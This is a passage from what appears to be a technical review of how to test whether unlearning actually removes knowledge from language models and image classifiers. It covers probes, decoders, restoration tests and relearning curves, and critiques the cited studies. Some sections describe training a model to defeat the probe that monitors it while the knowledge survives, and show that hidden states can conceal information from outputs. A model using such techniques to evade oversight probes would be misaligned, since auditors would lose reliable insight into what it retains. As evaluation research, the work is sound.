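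To remedy this, the paper fixes each class's output weights to the class's average hidden state, so that unlearning cannot simply turn the weights away from it. With this constraint, UNSIR lowered the probe score to 31.16% and kept 91.79% accuracy on the other classes. The retrained network's probe score was much higher, at 77.35%, so UNSIR's result resembles active damage to the forgotten class more than a lack of training on it. Random-label with the same constraint still had a probe score of 85.71%, above the retrained network's.

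### A decoder that writes the forgotten answer

A yes/no probe can miss information that takes several tokens to express. The tester can instead train a decoder that writes whole answers from the hidden states of one layer. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, which shares its title with a different paper by Wei and colleagues. To read each layer of an unlearned model, they trained a separate copy of the model's output layer to write forgotten answers from the hidden states of the layer being read. They trained on 80% of the forget questions and tested on the other 20%. For *TOFU*'s 400 questions about 20 invented authors, this split gives 320 training questions and 80 test questions.

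Nearly all the methods tested on *TOFU* leaked more from the hidden layers than from the output. On a set of news articles, the outputs of several models reproduced almost none of the forgotten text, but the decoders recovered a significant amount from multiple layers. When asked what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party, models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM (a version of NPO designed to withstand further training) answered 2004, 2000 and 2001. The decoders at layer 28 all wrote the correct year, 2005.

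The decoders recovered more hazardous content from RMU's hidden states than from those of the other methods, which was the sharpest contrast with earlier evidence. RMU's multiple-choice accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP was 31.2%, against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, and Li and colleagues' linear probes had not recovered the knowledge. Those probes were limited to choosing among four options, while the decoders could use everything relevant to a full answer, so the probes probably failed because the test was too limited.

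It is less clear how much of each answer came from the model rather than the decoder. A full output layer for the 1-billion-parameter Llama model used on *TOFU* has over 260 million weights, which is a lot of capacity for 320 training answers. The data was also split by question rather than by author. If the split was random, each author had about a 1% chance of having all 20 questions in the training set, so nearly every author in the training set also appeared in the test set. A decoder could learn an author's genre or home country from the training answers and reuse it on the test questions.

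Reisizadeh and colleagues do not report results for a decoder trained on a model that never saw the forget set, or for one trained on shuffled answers. Either control would show how much the decoder can supply by itself. The differences between methods are firmer evidence than the absolute scores, because every decoder was trained on the same questions.

They also propose a method, PARS, that trains the model to make such decoders fail. They claim it achieves perfect forgetting on *TOFU*, measured by whether the model's reply implies the correct answer. In their results table, however, PARS scores 13.0 on that measure, down from 26.7 before unlearning and below SimNPO's 15.6, so the forgetting is not perfect.

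### Information that two models share

Probe scores for the original and unlearned models do not show whether both carry the same information about the same items. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) tried to measure this overlap in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*. Their label Y is a text's membership in the forget set. Linear probes at each layer could predict Y after every major unlearning method the researchers tried, on *TOFU* and on MUSE, a benchmark of news articles and Harry Potter material.

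A probe's error rate e gives a minimum for the mutual information I(Y; Z), the number of bits that the hidden state Z carries about the label:

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − H₂(e)

H(Y) is the uncertainty in the label, and H₂(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). If half the texts are in the forget set, H(Y) is one bit, so a probe with a 10% error rate implies at least 0.53 bits of information about the label. The paper uses a looser form of this inequality. With only two labels, that form never requires the error to be above zero, so it can't be used to work out how much information a probe has found.

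Let B be the hidden state of the original model and U that of the unlearned model for the same text. Partial information decomposition splits what each carries about Y into a shared part and a unique part:

I(Y; B) = shared + unique to B

I(Y; U) = shared + unique to U

Goel and colleagues call the part unique to B "unlearned knowledge" and the shared part "residual knowledge". To estimate the shared part, they train one logistic probe on each model's final hidden layer and push the two probes to give the same prediction for every text. Their estimate is H(Y) minus the probes' average loss.

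Suppose the original model's hidden states reveal the label of every text, while the unlearned model's states reveal it for half the texts and carry no information about it for the rest. The probes can agree by assigning the correct label a probability of 100% for the first half and 50% for the others. Their average loss is then 0.5 bits, so of the original 1 bit of label information, 0.5 bits are shared and 0.5 bits are unlearned.

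Goel and colleagues found that residual knowledge correlated with how easily known attacks could reconstruct the forgotten data, which is a useful check that the measure tracks something real. They propose a risk score based on the hidden states, which a deployed model could use to decline sensitive questions. But the measure detects whether a text belongs to the forgotten set, which the hidden states can reveal without containing the facts in the text. Ren and colleagues' review showed that unlearning can teach a model to detect the forgotten subject, and such a detector makes membership easy to read even if the facts are gone. The decomposition does not solve this, because if the original model separates the texts by style and the unlearned model separates them with its new detector, the two probes still agree and the overlap still counts as residual knowledge.

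Calculating the overlap between the original and a reference model would show how much overlap exists without any memory of the forget set. The estimate is also a lower bound, as Goel and colleagues point out, so a high value is a warning. A value near zero cannot certify removal, although they suggest it might.

### One hidden state and two output layers

At the final hidden state h, the model's output layer computes a linear score for each token, z = Wh, and a linear probe does the same for each label. The probe's weights could replace the rows of W for the corresponding words, so the probe has no more capacity than the output layer. If the probe reads the right answer from the same state that produced a wrong one, the failure is in the output path, not in what the earlier layers computed.

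*RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, October 2026) compared hidden states with answers in models that describe videos, none of which had undergone unlearning. The models had to count how often an action repeats in 42,233 clips with between 1 and 20 repetitions. In real clips with 14 to 20 repetitions, the best of seven general models came within one of the correct count 22.2% of the time, against 65.6% for a specialist counting program. The strongest general models' answers clustered on a few numbers, and a linear probe of their final hidden states recovered the count substantially more accurately.

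The probe might have used a cue other than the repetitions, such as clip length, since longer clips tend to contain more repetitions. Khoshnoodi and Bargal therefore kept all clips from one source video on the same side of the split. They also made 10,000 artificial clips that all last four seconds, and the gap appeared in those too.

The argument applies to a removal claim only under two conditions. First, the probe must read the final hidden state, because if it succeeds at layer 15, any later layer could still be responsible for the wrong answer. Second, the tester must measure the gap in the original model. *RepProbe* shows that ordinary training can produce such a gap, so only an increase after the intervention is evidence of output gating. The probe also has an advantage over W, because it learns one task from labelled examples, while W has to work for every text the model writes.

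Reisizadeh and colleagues show that a model's output can reveal much less about a secret than its hidden state contains. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the scores, so if W is the matrix that maps the state to the scores, moving the state along a direction v doesn't change the output probabilities when Wv has the same entry for every token. If each entry of Wv is within ε of some constant, they prove that one output token carries at most ε² Var(μ) nats about the secret (a nat is about 1.44 bits), where μ is the average position along v for each value of the secret. With ε = 0.01 and a variance of 4, the limit is 0.0004 nats, although a probe could still read the position along v. The proof assumes that noise along v is normally distributed and independent of the secret. It shows that a network can hide information this way, but not that any unlearning method does so.

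A readout swap tests the output layer without training anything. The tester decodes the unlearned model's final hidden states with the original model's output layer. A study by He and colleagues used swaps between pretraining checkpoints of the same model. After the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia-1B gave "is" a higher score than "are". When the researchers applied the finished model's output layer to the same hidden state, "are" scored higher.

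The change in a token's score between two models splits exactly into three terms:

Δ(h·w) = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw

where w is the token's row in the output layer. In one dimension, suppose unlearning changes h from 2 to 1.5 and w from 1 to −1, so the score falls from 2 to −1.5. The change in the state alone accounts for −0.5, the change in the output layer for −4, and the two together for +1. With the original output layer, the unlearned state would still score 1.5.

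A successful swap is strong evidence because it uses no labels from which a readout could have learned the answer. A failed swap is much weaker evidence, since the state may have moved to a direction that neither output layer reads. He and colleagues saw this in two Pythia models, where probes could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's own output layer, or the output layer from any intermediate checkpoint, favoured the right verb. Some interventions also leave the output layer W unchanged. RMU, for example, trains only a few earlier layers. A swap then changes nothing, and the cause of the low scores must lie before the output layer.

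### Training against a probe

If a developer uses a probe during unlearning, the model may learn to defeat that probe and keep the information. Rupa and Andy tested this with texts that language models recite from memory, such as the opening of the MIT software licence. For each text, they wrote a control in a similar style that the model had not memorised. They trained a probe on all but one of the pairs to separate memorised texts from controls, then tested it on the remaining pair, so the probe had to find a general sign of memorisation to succeed.

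Part of what the probe detected had nothing to do with memory. In the middle layers of Mistral-7B, a probe could tell two unmemorised paraphrases apart about 80% of the time, so Rupa and Andy subtracted the score for such pairs from the main score. Even after the subtraction, the gap averaged 0.188 in a Pythia-70M network with random weights, compared with 0.323 in the trained network. The random network's gap disappeared in the last layer, where the trained network's was still 0.241. Without this control, a tester could easily mistake a property of the text or the architecture for something the model learned.

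Better evidence of surviving memory comes from a tiny transformer that had memorised nine secrets. Rupa and Andy trained it to imitate a second network that had never memorised them. The lowest probability reported for the secrets fell from 0.978 to 0.000026. At its best layer, the probe scored 1.000 before this training and 0.922 after it, compared with 0.661 on the second network. The residual score is (0.922 − 0.661) / (1.000 − 0.661), or 0.77, even though the two networks' outputs were nearly the same.

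Rupa and Andy's own method, probe-geometry alignment (PGA), penalises the difference between each memorised text and its control along the direction that the probe reads. On Pythia-70M, a new probe then had an accuracy of 0.000 at the last layer. A probe with no information should be right about half the time, so they conclude that training had reversed the readout and that flipping the probe's sign recovers the classes in full. A careless audit could report the 0.000 as complete erasure. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting the larger of the accuracy a and 1 − a.

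That correction can also give a perfect score to a direction that doesn't separate memorised texts from controls in general. Suppose the differences between three memorised texts and their controls, along some direction, are +1, +1 and −2, which average zero. A probe trained on any two of these differences gets the third wrong, because two positives predict a positive, while +1 and −2 have a negative average and predict a negative. Accuracy is therefore 0 and the corrected score is 1, but flipping the sign would not help with a fourth text. PGA could produce this pattern because it pushes these differences towards zero. The tester should choose the sign on validation texts and then score the probe with that sign on other texts.

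The correction also raises the scores of useless probes. Over seven independent guesses, the average corrected score is 0.656, not 0.5. When Rupa and Andy shuffled the labels for Pythia-70M and took the best corrected score from layers two to six, 5% of the results were about 0.929 or higher. So a corrected score of 0.9 from this small set of texts is not convincing by itself.

Other readouts give better evidence that PGA left information behind. PGA's penalty applied only to the last token's state, so Rupa and Andy averaged the states over all the tokens and trained new probes on the averages. Linear probes scored between 0.914 and 0.955 at layers three to five, and the best of eight kinds of classifier reached 0.979. When they extended PGA's training to these averages, the linear scores fell to between 0.548 and 0.568, which is close to chance. Yet the best non-linear classifier still scored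 0.789 at layer three, and the last layer was back at 0.929. In Mistral-7B, PGA lowered the score to between 0.500 and 0.714 at the five layers it targeted, but an untargeted layer still scored 0.881.

An intervention can defeat a probe at one position or layer without removing the information. If a model was trained to defeat a probe, the tester should check it with probes that were not used in training, and vary the layer, position and type of classifier.

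A probe can also detect information that the model barely uses. Rupa and Andy deleted the probe's direction from layer four of the original Pythia-70M by replacing each hidden state h with h − (h·w)w, where w is that direction scaled to length 1. The memorisation gap at that layer fell from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the texts. The average log-probability per token fell by at most 0.116, so even in the text with the largest drop, a typical token remained about 89% as likely as before. Later layers also partly rebuilt the deleted signal from what remained in the hidden states.

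## Testing whether what remains can be used or relearned

A successful probe doesn't show that the model's own later layers can use the information it found. To check this, testers run restoration tests, in which they repair or replace part of a hidden state and see whether the model's own output returns. The weights may still store the target even when a probe fails, because a hidden state holds only what one text or picture brought out. Testers therefore also run relearning tests, in which they train the model briefly and see whether the target comes back faster, or more widely, than in a reference model.

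The toy model from the first section shows how a restoration test can mislead. If the developer added 10 to the coordinate, a tester can subtract 10 and recover every answer, so the rest of the model could still use the information. If the developer set the coordinate to 0, a tester can also recover every answer by copying in the original model's +2 or −2, but then the information comes entirely from the original model rather than the altered state.

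### Putting the original model's features back

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested twelve ways of making an image classifier forget a class in *Suppression or Deletion*. They took a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a large general photo collection, and fine-tuned it on ten classes, from CIFAR-10 in one experiment and ImageNette in another. The class to forget was birds in CIFAR-10 and gas pumps in ImageNette.

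Researchers used a sparse autoencoder to find features that were usually active on the forgotten class and rarely active on others, and kept 20 for birds and 40 for gas pumps. Deleting the bird features at layer 9 lowered accuracy on birds by 98.6 percentage points and changed accuracy on the other classes by 0.18 points, so the features were specific to birds.

For the restoration, they ran each picture through both the original and the unlearned model and changed every selected feature from u, its value in the unlearned model, to

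u + 10(o − u)

where o is its value in the original. A factor of 1 instead of 10 would simply copy the original's value. With 10, a feature that is 0 in the unlearned model and 3 in the original becomes 30. The unlearned model's remaining layers then produced the answer.

| Method | Birds, before | Birds, restored at layer 9 | Gas pumps, before | Gas pumps, restored at layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
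| Retrained without the class | 0.00% | 99.60% | 0.00% | 84.83% |
| Random-label | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 82.82% |
| SCRUB | 6.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% | 0.52% |
| L1-Sparse | 0.00% | 99.10% | 0.00% | 91.17% |
| SalUn | 0.00% | 72.80% | 0.00% | 97.14% |
| SSD | 1.30% | 26.40% | 0.00% | 21.59% |
| EU-K | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most of the methods only suppress the class, but the top row makes that hard to accept as it stands. The retrained model was fine-tuned from the pretrained weights on only the other nine classes, yet restoration still brought its accuracy on birds to 99.6%. Of the eleven other methods, only three had higher restored accuracy on birds at this layer, by 0.4 points each, and only two had higher restored accuracy on gas pumps. With the retrained model as the floor, the denominator of the residual score R for birds is close to zero,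 so this test cannot detect removal.

The researchers attribute the result to pretraining. The transformer had learned robust features of such objects before it saw CIFAR-10, and retraining on nine classes did not remove them. The retrained model is therefore the right comparison for testing whether an intervention removed what the model learned from the CIFAR-10 bird pictures. Testing whether the model has no concept of a bird requires a comparison model that started from random weights or was pretrained without birds.

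The restored values came from a model that had just recognised the bird, so leftover features are not the only possible explanation. The retrained model had never learned which pictures to call "bird". Its training had only lowered the "bird" score on pictures of the other nine classes, so a hidden state unlike any of those classes may give "bird" the highest score by default. Injecting random features of the same size would test this, but Jang and colleagues do not report doing so.

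The 0% for EU-K, which resets some layers, is also ambiguous. Jang and colleagues call it effective deletion, but resetting a layer destroys its ability to use the features that the tester puts back, so the model would fail this test even if earlier layers still computed them. The result also depends on which layer is tested. SCRUB's restored accuracy on gas pumps was 0.52% at layer 9 and 95.87% at layer 10.

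### Amplifying what the model still has

A tester can strengthen a signal already in the altered model instead of borrowing from the original. *Association Restoration Test* does this for learned shortcuts. In Waterbirds, one of its three main sets of pictures, 3,498 land birds in the training data appear on land and only 184 on water, while most water birds appear on water. A classifier trained on these pictures partly judges the bird by its background. The intervention should remove this link but keep the model's knowledge of both birds and backgrounds.

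Within each kind of bird, the researchers take the average hidden state for one background minus the average for the other, after reducing the part that separates the two kinds of bird. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction u. They then change each hidden state h to

h + 2(u·(h − μ))u

where μ is the average state for that kind of bird. The change triples the picture's own deviation along u, and the model's original output layer classifies the result. If the output layer still uses the shortcut, more pictures with an unusual background should get the label that matches the background.

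The table shows how much the rate of such errors rose, in percentage points. All the networks started from the same pretrained ResNet-50, and each figure is an average over five runs. CelebA links hair colour with gender, and SpuCoDogs links a dog's size with an indoor or outdoor setting.

| Model | Waterbirds | CelebA | SpuCoDogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the shortcut | 35.9 | 17.2 | 32.0 |
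| Retrained on balanced data | −7.0 | 9.8 | −10.0 |
| GroupDRO | 17.6 | 12.3 | −4.3 |
| NegGrad+, adapted | 37.0 | 19.0 | 34.4 |
| SCRUB, adapted | 38.4 | 19.8 | 44.4 |

GroupDRO is a training method that gives extra weight to the group with the most errors. The adapted methods are unlearning methods that the researchers changed to target the shortcut instead of a class. On Waterbirds and SpuCoDogs, the original and retrained models are more than 40 points apart, so the test distinguishes a model that relies on the shortcut from one that does not. On CelebA, the gap is only 7.4 points, with standard deviations of about 3.

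Probes would not have shown the differences between methods. They could read the background about as well from the hidden states of the treated Waterbirds models (84.6% on average) as from those of the original (85.0%). On SpuCoDogs, amplification restored the shortcut in the adapted SCRUB model but not in the GroupDRO model, although probes could still read the setting in both.

Amplifying random directions lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.1 points or less on average, compared with 16.5 to 32.2 points for the real directions. This is a weak control, because a random direction in a space of 2,048 coordinates usually captures very little of a hidden state, so tripling that component hardly changes the state. A more demanding control amplified the direction that separates the two labels. On SpuCoDogs, this lowered worst-group accuracy by 28.0 points, almost the same as the real direction's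 28.3. But shortcut errors fell by 1.0 point with the label direction and rose by 25.2 points with the real one, so the rise in shortcut errors is better evidence than the loss of accuracy.

A model can also pass the amplification test while keeping the information. The researchers took the adapted NegGrad+ model, froze everything except its output layer and retrained that layer on both normal and amplified hidden states. On Waterbirds, the rate of shortcut errors under amplification fell from 86.5% to 23.3%, although the hidden states had not changed. Passing shows that one output layer does not respond to amplification along one direction, and a different intervention might still bring back the shortcut.

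Shone and Dunlap ran a restoration test in language models by repairing a few neurons, and the test used the altered model's own computation. If such a repair doesn't bring answers back, the tester may have repaired the wrong part.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Relearning tests can also supply the answer they are meant to test for. If a tester trains an unlearned model on the sentence "Daniel Marsh was born in Gaborone" and then asks for Marsh's birthplace, a correct answer may come from that sentence.

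Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, split the facts to be forgotten into two sets, T and V, chosen so that nobody could infer one fact from the others. The developer unlearns both sets, then the tester retrains the model on T and scores it only on V. Training on T cannot teach the facts in V, but it can undo a general block on outputting facts of that kind, because the intervention treated both sets the same way.

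They define removal by a thought experiment. Had the true answer to a question been different, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. If Y is the answer, θ the original weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning, this means

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I denotes mutual information, as in the previous section. High accuracy on V shows that I is above zero, but low accuracy only suggests that it is small.

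The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. One set of facts covered the years of twentieth-century events, and two others came from multiple-choice exams. Each set had 628 questions in T and 157 in V. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain text but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a model that had only learned to avoid certain sentences would not pass. They retrained for up to six passes through T, tried six learning rates, and kept the best result.

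Their measure is the recovery rate:

accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method when the intervention had lowered accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. The rate compares the unlearned model with the original after both are retrained, although the abstract describes it as a percentage of the accuracy before unlearning. It also includes correct guesses. If the original scores 70% after retraining, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the unlearned model has (61.6 − 25) / (70 − 25), or 0.81, of the original's advantage over guessing, which is still most of the knowledge.

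The result was different for birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high for RMU but below 35% for the two other methods. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen the birthdays, and it scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones, slightly above guessing. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, a recovery rate below 35% is about as low as the control's score. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes that unlearning easily reverses. This explanation is tentative because they tried only one such set, but it is a reason for caution with *TOFU* and other benchmarks that teach a model invented facts shortly before removing them.

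They also built a model in which they knew the facts would survive unlearning. They taught it birthdays with the later half of its layers frozen, so the facts had to be in the earlier half. Then they froze the earlier half and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the later layers. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays and was 82% on the retained ones. Retraining on some of the forgotten birthdays quickly raised accuracy on others to 83%.

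The researchers acknowledge two limits of this design. If an intervention hides each fact in a separate part of the network, exposing the facts in T may not expose those in V. A skill such as programming also does not divide into independent pieces, so a tester cannot rule out that training on one part taught another.

### Which training text brings the knowledge back

Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that training on unrelated data could almost completely restore performance after RMU and another unlearning method, LLMU. As in the held-out design, the retraining can't have taught the model the answers directly, because the unrelated text doesn't contain them.

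*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) suggests that the form of the retraining text matters more than its topic. Models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or SCRUB regained more of the lost knowledge from texts with sentences built like those in the forget set than from texts on the same topic. This held whether the researchers updated all the weights or only a small added set. In the Marsh example, retraining on "Helen Ortiz was born in Lima" would then restore more than retraining on an essay about Marsh's novels. A tester who retrains only on texts about the same topic could therefore miss surviving knowledge. In the held-out design, T and V usually share their form, which may help explain why recovery was so high.

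### Imitating a model that never learned the target

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examined an intervention that was ideal by every output measure. The researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same size on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the reference model's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the difference was close to zero.

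Next they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and used the rate at which each model relearned Korean fastest. The imitator relearned it much faster than the reference model it imitated. A third network, which started from random weights and learned to imitate the same outputs, relearned Korean about as fast as the reference model. Before the retraining, the two imitators behaved almost identically, but they had started from different weights, so the faster one's advantage must have come from what remained in its weights.

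A second experiment makes it unlikely that the bilingual model relearned faster only because it had twice as much training. In this experiment, the target was multiplication and division, and the researchers replaced the missing problems in the reference model's data with more English text, so that both models trained for 1,000 steps. The imitator again relearned faster.

A model could therefore get a perfect score on forget quality or FADE and still store the target in its weights.

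Training a random-weight imitator may also make unlearning harder to reverse. Lee and colleagues first unlearned the target with an ordinary method and then trained a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model. In some cases the fresh network relearned almost as slowly as the reference. It worked less well when the unlearning had been poor. With RMU on arithmetic, the unlearned model still got 6.8% of the forbidden problems right and only 62% of the permitted ones, and the fresh network relearned faster than those taught by better models. Because training a fresh network takes a lot of compute, they also tried adding noise to the unlearned weights and repairing the damage by imitation. At its strongest setting, this method matched the reference's resistance to relearning with 60–80% of the compute. On a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, where they had enough compute for only a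 little repair, it lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%.

### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) classifies outcomes by whether knowledge meant to be kept collapsed along with the target, which the paper calls catastrophic forgetting, and whether brief relearning restored the target. The relearning data was the same size as the forget set. The table gives accuracy for Yi-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model, on arXiv abstracts and GitHub code. Each triple shows the score before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning.

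| Intervention | Forget set | Retain set | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with a retain term, 1 request | 78.9 → 71.0 → about 77 | 65.5 → 58.5 → about 65 | Reversible, not catastrophic |
| Gradient ascent, 100 requests | 78.9 → 9.1 → 80.0 | 65.5 → 6.2 → 65.0 | Reversible, catastrophic |
| The same at six times the learning rate | 78.9 → 0.0 → 2.1 | 65.5 → 0.0 → 1.8 | Irreversible, catastrophic |
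| WAGLE, 50 requests | 37.8 after unlearning, then 46.9 | 55.9 after unlearning, then 58.3 | Seemingly irreversible, not catastrophic |

In the top three rows, the relearning data was the forget set itself. The return to 80.0 is therefore weak evidence by itself, because the researchers trained the model on the material they scored and did not run the same training on a model that had never seen that material. The retain-set column is much more informative, because accuracy there rose from 6.2 to 65.0 even though the relearning data did not include those texts. Such a small amount of training could hardly have retaught the model all of that, so the 100 requests must have suppressed a great deal of knowledge without erasing it.

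The third row does not show successful unlearning either. The model lost everything, and this amount of training could not repair it. Hidden states give an early sign of the difference. Xu and colleagues measured how far the average hidden state moved along the two main directions of variation in the original model. At the lower learning rate, the distance was 11.5 after unlearning and 1.4 after relearning. At the higher rate, it was 133 after unlearning and 105 after relearning.

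WAGLE, which changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set, came closest to lasting and selective forgetting. But the researchers tested this by retraining the model on half of the retain set or on unrelated text, without any of the forget set. In their main experiments, retraining on 10% of the forget set had been enough to restore performance. They report no such run for WAGLE, so its forgetting may only seem lasting. WAGLE also lowered the model's score on the retain set by 9.6 points, and retraining recovered only 2.4 of them.

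The label "reversible" can also be applied to a model that did not recover. The paper gives NPO after six requests as an example of mild damage that relearning easily restores, but its table shows forget-set accuracy falling from 71.6 to 71.2 after relearning.

### Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

If fine-tuning leaves the target knowledge in the weights, a developer can try to keep it from getting there, most simply by filtering the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on the full data and some on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every document with two or more terms from a blocklist, or 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. A two-stage filter, which passed flagged documents to a classifier,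 used less than 1% as much compute as training.

The comparison models had trained on the full data and then received post-training safeguards, mainly circuit breaking, which pushes the hidden states for unwanted text away from their original directions, much as RMU does. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject, more than ten times as much as the comparison models withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Like the retrained image classifier, the filtered models could still use the removed information when it was supplied, in their case in the prompt, which confirms that using supplied information isn't evidence of having stored it.

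Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text, and classifiers miss some of it. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instead use selective gradient masking, which reserves some neurons and attention heads for the target subject. When a training text is on that subject, the method blocks updates to all the other weights. When a text is known to be harmless, the method switches off the reserved part so that the model learns to work without it. Texts with uncertain labels train the whole network. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. GRAM, from the first section, also gives a subject its own removable part.

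The method's advantage over filtering comes from the uncertain texts. In a smaller bilingual model, unlabelled texts in the target language still mostly updated the reserved part, so the method removed more knowledge of that language than filtering did when the labels were incomplete.

The relearning comparison used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the knowledge to remove. Shilov and colleagues counted how many tokens of biology text each treated model had to be trained on before it predicted biology text as well as an untreated model.

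| Model | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The masked model needed about seven times as much retraining as the RMU model, and as much as the model with the strictest filter. Masking took 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. As with GRAM, though, the model was small and the score measured only text prediction.

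The setups differ too much to rank these methods against one another.

| Study | Model size | Training data | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100 million | 2 billion tokens, half of them Korean | A model trained only on the English half |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | English Wikipedia | RMU and two data filters |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 550 billion tokens | Post-training safeguards on an unfiltered model |

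### Reading a relearning curve

A relearning curve plots a model's score against the amount of retraining. Suppose a developer has made a model forget the randomly chosen birthplaces of 500 invented authors. The tester retrains the model on 400 of them and holds out the other 100, then does the same with a reference model.

| Training steps | Unlearned, 400 authors | Unlearned, other 100 | Reference, 400 authors | Reference, other 100 |
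|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| 50 | 62% | 45% | 21% | 4% |
| 500 | 99% | 61% | 98% | 5% |

By step 500 both models know the 400 birthplaces, so a tester who looked only at the final score would find no difference. At step 50 the unlearned model is well ahead, which suggests that it is recovering the birthplaces rather than learning them. The test on the 100 held-back authors confirms this, because neither model saw their birthplaces during retraining. If the original model scores 93% on this test after the same training, the residual score is (61 − 5) / (93 − 5), or 0.64.

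Some targets, such as a language, do not split into independent facts, and then speed is the main evidence. If a model needs N tokens to reach a fixed score, the saving is

1 − N_unlearned / N_reference

With the strictest filter as the reference for biology, RMU's saving is 1 − 13/92, or 0.86, and that of gradient masking is 0.

The choice of reference model affects this number, because knowledge of neighbouring subjects also speeds up learning. The model whose training data was filtered only for biology articles needed 7 million fewer tokens than the one whose filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environment articles. Some of that difference may come from biology that the narrower filter missed, and some from chemistry that helped the model learn biology.

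The reference model must have all the knowledge the developer meant to keep, because related knowledge could speed up relearning enough to reverse the verdict. Suppose a model has unlearned French but kept Spanish, and relearns French in 38 million tokens. A reference model with neither language needs 60 million tokens, which gives a saving of 0.37 and suggests that French survived. A reference model with Spanish needs 40 million, which reduces the saving to 0.05.

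Even a well-matched reference model can recover more than expected. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) reports results for image classifiers retrained without one of ten classes. All of them scored 0% on the missing class before relearning. The paper's own relearning procedure raised their scores to between 12.2% and 54.1%, depending on the class, and an older procedure raised them to between 2.9% and 17.8%. An unlearned model that reaches 40% with the paper's procedure could therefore be far above its reference for one class and below it for another.

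A model can relearn slowly even if it still has the knowledge, because some methods make a network hard to fine-tune without removing anything. Deeb and Roger tested a model protected by RepNoise, which adds noise to hidden states to make fine-tuning harder. After trying many learning rates and training lengths, they got accuracy on the held-out facts as high as from fine-tuning the original model. Testers should therefore try the same range of settings on every model and compare the best results. It also helps to train every model on facts about invented authors that none of them has seen. If a model learns these slowly too, it is probably damaged or hard to train, and its slow relearning of the target knowledge is not evidence of removal.

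Testing with relearning curves also requires several reference models, as in *Erased, but Not Gone*. If five reference models need between 35 and 48 million tokens, an unlearned model that needs 38 million is within their range. When the target knowledge came from pretraining and no reference model exists, the tester can still measure accuracy on held-out facts against the score expected from guessing, but cannot tell how much of any faster learning comes from related knowledge.

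## Combining the measures into a diagnosis

Fast relearning suggests that the weights still store something, but it doesn't show why the model stopped answering. A model that only refuses to answer relearns quickly, and a model whose hidden states have lost the target knowledge can too. To tell these cases apart, the tester compares the model's scores on several measures with the pattern that each kind of change should produce.

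### The expected patterns

In the table, "high" means that the model keeps most of the original's advantage over the reference model, so the residual score R is near 1. "Low" means that R is near 0, and "varies" means that the result depends on the wording, the scoring or where the tester looks.

| Case | Free answers | Recognition | Existence | Reasoning | Reconstruction | New probe | Restoration | Relearning |
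|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Low | High | High | High | Varies | High | High | Fast |
| Late output suppression | Low | Varies | Varies | High | Low | High | High | Fast |
| State disruption | Low | Low | Low | Varies | Low | High | High | Fast |
| Representation removal | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Varies |
| General damage | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Varies | Varies | Varies |

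These entries are predictions based on how each change works, not averages of published results. The five behavioural columns, from free answers to reconstruction, arrange existing tests, but together they are not a standard battery with known error rates.

**Refusal.** A refusing model fails when it writes its own reply but usually succeeds when the scoring excludes refusals. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) scored the same real-world knowledge in three formats. After they trained Qwen3-VL-8B to answer "I don't know", its score on text questions about the targets fell from 59.5 to 13.7 in open replies and from 78.4 to 38.9 in fill-in-the-blank items, but stayed at 86 on multiple-choice questions. The hidden states should be nearly intact too. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that concepts often remained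 recoverable when a prompt told the model to avoid them, though a prompt is a milder intervention than training.

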